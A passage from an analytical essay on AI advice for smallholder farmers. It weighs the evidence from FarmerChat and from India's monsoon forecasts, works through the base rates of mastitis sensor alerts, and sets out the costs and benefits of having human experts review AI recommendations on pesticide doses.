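| Remembered at least one of their questions | 96% |
| Said they had acted on an answer | 66% |
| Acted in a way that matched the answer at least partly | 49% |
| Acted in a way that matched it completely | About 24% |

This is a better measure than asking people whether they follow the advice, because some farmers who said they followed it had done something else. In one case, FarmerChat recommended rearing black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticide.

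The survey had no comparison group, so some farmers might have done what FarmerChat recommended even if they hadn't asked it. The survey measured whether farmers followed the advice, not whether it was right. About half of the farmers had been to university or polytechnic, so the results may not hold for farmers with less schooling. Although 78% said their season had gone much better because of the app, they had no way of knowing how it would have gone without it.

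Farmers who understood the advice could not always act on it. Of the 137 farmers who had not applied any advice in the past month, most said they still planned to, but 19% mentioned a lack of money and 7% couldn't get what the app recommended. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys maize, but recommends a spray she can't afford. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which draws on pilots in Kenya and Bihar, concludes that farmers will need other services alongside AI advice to ease these constraints. A simpler improvement would be for the app to ask farmers what they can spend before it recommends anything.

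*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered randomised trial of FarmerChat that should provide better evidence. It covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. A quarter of the villages get help installing the app, a quarter see a video meant to raise farmers' ambitions, a quarter get both and a quarter get neither. The main outcomes are use of advice, knowledge, farming practices and farmers' say in decisions, and the secondary outcomes are productivity and income. Measuring these separately matters because a farmer may use the app without changing anything, or harvest more maize and spend the whole gain on fertiliser. The trial runs until March 2027 and has not yet reported results.

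*Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) reports a trial of digital advice among 1,760 households in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The advice came through an agent, through an app that farmers used themselves, or through both. Between 2023 and 2025, awareness and adoption of sustainable land practices were higher among farmers who used the app, directly or through an agent, than in control villages. The service may not have used AI, and adopting a practice does not prove that a farmer earned more from it. If the comparison left out farmers who were offered the app but ignored it, part of the difference could also be because the farmers who used it were keener to begin with.

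Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* mentions two earlier services that had limited effects, text-message advice in India and training videos in Burkina Faso. Large user numbers are therefore weak evidence of benefit.

### India's monsoon forecasts

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to 38 million farmers in 13 states, forecasting when the monsoon would start in their area. The date matters because a farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the seedlings and have to buy seed again if a dry spell follows. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the forecasts in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They defined the start of the monsoon as the first proper wet spell that isn't soon followed by a long dry spell.

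The messages gave probabilities because farmers with the same forecast can have good reasons to act differently. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rains will continue. Sowing now earns an extra 4,000 rupees if they do and costs 8,000 if they don't:

0.7 × 4,000 − 0.3 × 8,000 = +400

Another farmer would have to borrow at high interest to replace her seed, so a failed sowing would cost her 12,000:

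0.7 × 4,000 − 0.3 × 12,000 = −800

The first farmer should sow and the second should wait. A message telling everyone to sow would be wrong for the second, and the ministry can't tell which farmer is which. Sending probabilities works only if farmers understand them, so Precision Development (2025), a nonprofit that worked on the messages, tested several rounds of wording with farmers.

The AI models were not good enough by themselves. More than a week ahead, they did not reliably beat what a farmer could work out from past seasons and the fact that the rain hadn't come yet. In one region, rainfall records put the chance of the monsoon starting in the week after 26 June at only 9%, because it has usually started by then. But a farmer who is still waiting on 26 June knows that this is a late year. The right figure for her is

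chance it starts next week / chance it has not started by now = 0.09 / 0.214 ≈ 0.42, or 42%

Aitken and colleagues built this reasoning into a statistical model and combined it with two AI weather models. One week ahead, the combined forecast scored about 15% better than the farmer's own reasoning on a standard accuracy measure, and the advantage shrank over the following weeks. Designers of other tools could also test their advice against what users already know, which is a much stronger test than comparing it with a naive baseline.

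In 2025, the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, which the forecasts predicted well. But in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains started before the first message went out. Each area was roughly 200 km across, so the forecasts couldn't show differences between villages.

Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told Precision Development that the forecast gave him the confidence to switch to more profitable crops. His story doesn't show how many other farmers changed their plans. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded Precision Development and helped design the forecasts, estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. His estimate is not a measurement of what farmers gained in 2025.

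The best evidence on how farmers respond comes from an earlier trial of a forecast that did not use these AI models. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) ran the trial in 250 villages in Telangana, India, and reported it in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*. According to the University of Chicago, farmers there had tended to wait until the rain reached them, when it can be too late to change crops or plant more land. The trial's forecast came about 40 days before the monsoon. Farmers who got worse news than they expected cultivated less land and cut some of their spending, while those who got better news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. The researchers also gave some villages insurance instead of a forecast. Farmers in those villages invested more but did not change their crops, so the forecast seems to have had an effect that protection from losses alone did not.

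J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, reports that this forecast would have been right in about 73% of the past 50 years. If seasons are independent, a new user has a 47% chance of seeing it fail at least once in the first two seasons. Dietvorst's experiments suggest that some farmers would then stop using it, even if it would help them over ten years. Telling farmers in advance to expect a wrong forecast about one year in four might help them keep using it.

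A single harvest is a poor test of a forecast, because a cautious farmer who waits when there is a 30% risk of a dry spell will usually see no dry spell. Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions, which is also easier than measuring profit. This makes sense for a forecast that has already proved accurate and that farmers understand. On its own, it would be a dangerous test, because farmers who trust a bad forecast change their decisions too.

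In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-assisted forecasts. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Rediff, 2026) reports that they cover 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) up to four weeks ahead, with an error of about four days. They are far more local than the 2025 forecasts, but still not specific to a single field. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that the department's separate forecast of the monsoon's arrival in the southern state of Kerala was nine days too early that year. About half of India's cultivated land depends on rain alone, and a farmer on such land who sows nine days early may have no way to keep the seedlings alive until the rain comes.

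### Why most mastitis alerts are false

On dairy farms with milking robots, nobody looks at the milk before the machine starts, so sensors have to detect signs of mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, for example by measuring how well the milk conducts electricity. *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010) proposed that a system should detect at least 80% of cases and raise no alert for at least 99% of healthy milkings. None of the 16 studies it reviewed met all its requirements. Sensors may well have improved since then, but even if a system meets this target, most of its alerts will be false.

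Suppose a cow has mastitis at one in every 1,000 milkings. In 10,000 milkings, the system would give these results:

| | Mastitis | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| No alert | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only eight of the 108 alerts are right. In general, let b be the share of milkings with mastitis, s the share of those that trigger an alert, and f the share of healthy milkings that trigger one. The chance that an alert is right is

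s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999) ≈ 7%

Detecting every case would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 9%, while cutting false alarms from 1% of healthy milkings to 0.1% would raise it to 44%. A manufacturer that wants workers to trust the alerts should therefore reduce false alarms first.

The alerts are still useful if the worker responds with a quick check. A herd of 100 cows, each milked two and a half times a day, reaches 10,000 milkings in 40 days, so the worker gets fewer than three alerts a day. At ten minutes each, checking those cows takes less than half an hour a day, and each is about 74 times as likely to have mastitis as a cow picked at random. Giving antibiotics after every alert would be a bad idea, because the farm would treat 100 healthy cows for every eight sick ones and have to throw away their milk.

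Alert fatigue is a danger because the system will flag about 12 healthy cows for each sick one. The farm could reduce false alarms by waiting for two alerts in a row. If false alarms were unrelated, only one healthy cow in 10,000 would trigger both alerts, compared with 64% of sick cows. But some healthy cows' milk may trigger the sensor at every milking, and waiting delays treatment by about half a day. Workers also have to keep checking cows without alerts, because the system misses two of the ten cases.

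More than 10,000 extension workers use India's National Pest Surveillance System, which uses AI to detect infestations and covers 436 pests, according to the news site IndiAgri. If the system's accuracy is similar across pests, a larger share of its warnings will be false for rare pests than for common ones. If an extension worker passes on a false warning without checking the field, the farmer could pay for a spray that wasn't needed.

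### Starting with advice that farmers can undo

A farm service could begin with advice that costs little to follow, such as scouting, which means walking through a field to look for pests. Let q be the chance that a pest warning is right, S the cost of spraying and c the cost of scouting. If the farmer can recognise the pest and a short delay does no harm, scouting before spraying pays when

(1 − q)·S > c

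If a warning has a 40% chance of being right and spraying costs $20, scouting first takes $2 of labour and saves an average of $12 in needless spraying. The farmer also learns whether the warning was right that same day instead of at harvest. A service could use those results to find out how often its warnings are right before it recommends any spraying.

Trial plots suit advice that farmers can't test by looking, such as advice to plant a new seed variety. A farmer who plants it on a tenth of her land risks at most about a tenth of her harvest. On her own, she would need decades to detect a 5% gain, but she can spot a disaster in one season. The service can pool results from many farms to measure smaller effects. A trial plot is a bad idea when it puts the rest of the farm at risk. For instance, pests can spread from an unsprayed strip to the whole field.

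Advice on planting dates belongs near the end of a staged rollout, since a farmer cannot take back seed already in the ground. The service can first test its forecasts on past seasons, which is close to shadow mode. Aitken and colleagues did this for 2000 to 2024, and again for 1965 to 1978.

The fourth option is to refer uncertain cases to an agronomist. FarmerChat's developers already send experts questions where the model's confidence was low, but the experts' corrections improve later answers and may come too late for the farmer who asked. With a live referral, the app would hold back the uncertain part of its answer, such as a dose, until an agronomist had checked it. It could still tell the farmer immediately what to look for and how to avoid making things worse.

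Most of this is untested as a way to introduce AI advice. None of the evaluations of FarmerChat or the monsoon forecasts compared farmers who started with scouting or trial plots with farmers who got all the advice at once, and none measured live referral. The monsoon programmes did grow in steps. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot that reached 9.45 million farmers in India, and the news site Goemkarponn reports that the meteorological department completed two trial runs before its 2026 launch. These steps tested the forecasts and their delivery. But a pilot that reaches millions of farmers does little to limit the harm from a bad forecast, so most of the protection had to come from testing the forecasts on past seasons.

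### When there is no adviser to ask

An obvious objection to human review is that poor countries have too few reviewers. Pethe puts the number of farmers per public extension worker at about 1,150 in India and 5,000 in Kenya. In India, these workers reach 10% of farm households, and large farmers are 22 times more likely to see one than farmers with less than a hectare.

If each Kenyan farmer asked ten questions a year and each answer took three minutes to review, one extension worker would need 2,500 hours a year for reviews, which is more than a full-time job and would leave no time for visits. If an agronomist costs $5 an hour, each review costs 25 cents, or $2.50 per farmer per year. Devex cites an average total cost of $1.75 per farmer per year for 15 digital advice services in 2021. Reviewing every answer would more than double that cost, so a service with a fixed budget would reach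 less than half as many farmers.

Those people would not necessarily get better advice elsewhere. Many would ask a neighbour or the shop that sells the pesticide. So the objection is a good one against reviewing every answer, but it fails against reviewing the few that could ruin somebody. With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the cost rule gives the error rate above which a 25-cent review pays for itself, leaving aside good advice that the reviewer rejects by mistake:

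| Advice | Loss if wrong | Review pays if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken feed | $5 | 8.3% |
| Pesticide dose for a maize field | $200 | 0.21%, or one in 480 |
| The same dose, for a family with no savings | Equivalent to $1,000 | 0.04%, or one in 2,400 |

The losses are invented, but the last row matters most. A $200 loss may force a poor family to sell a cow or go without food, so the harm is much larger than the price of the maize. Even one or two dangerous doses in 200 answers, within the range Singh and colleagues found, would be well above the threshold in both pesticide rows. If pesticide questions made up one in 20 of all questions, reviewing them all would cost about 13 cents per farmer per year and take the Kenyan extension worker about 125 hours.

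Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. A farmer without an app usually does what she did last year, which may produce less than her land could but has fed her family before. If she tries something new on an app's advice, she puts that food supply at risk. The case for acting quickly is therefore stronger when a pest is already eating the crop than when the advice is to change a method that works.

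Local people can do some of the checking. Digital Green's *Women Who Grow* describes community workers in the Indian state of Odisha who use FarmerChat to answer farmers' questions, so farmers no longer have to wait for a horticulture expert's periodic visit. These workers may notice that an answer doesn't suit the local soil or season, though they would probably find it harder to spot a wrong pesticide dose. Digital Green's account is promotional and doesn't report how often workers catch errors. In Kenya, one farmer told 60 Decibels that he confirms recommendations with the agrovet, a shop that sells farm supplies. The shop might catch a banned product, but it has little reason to tell him he doesn't need to spray.

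A provider that considers only its own budget will review too little of its advice, because it pays for the reviews while farmers bear the losses from errors. A government or charity that funds such a service could correct this by requiring experts to review pesticide doses, or by making the provider compensate farmers who lose a crop because they followed a wrong dose.
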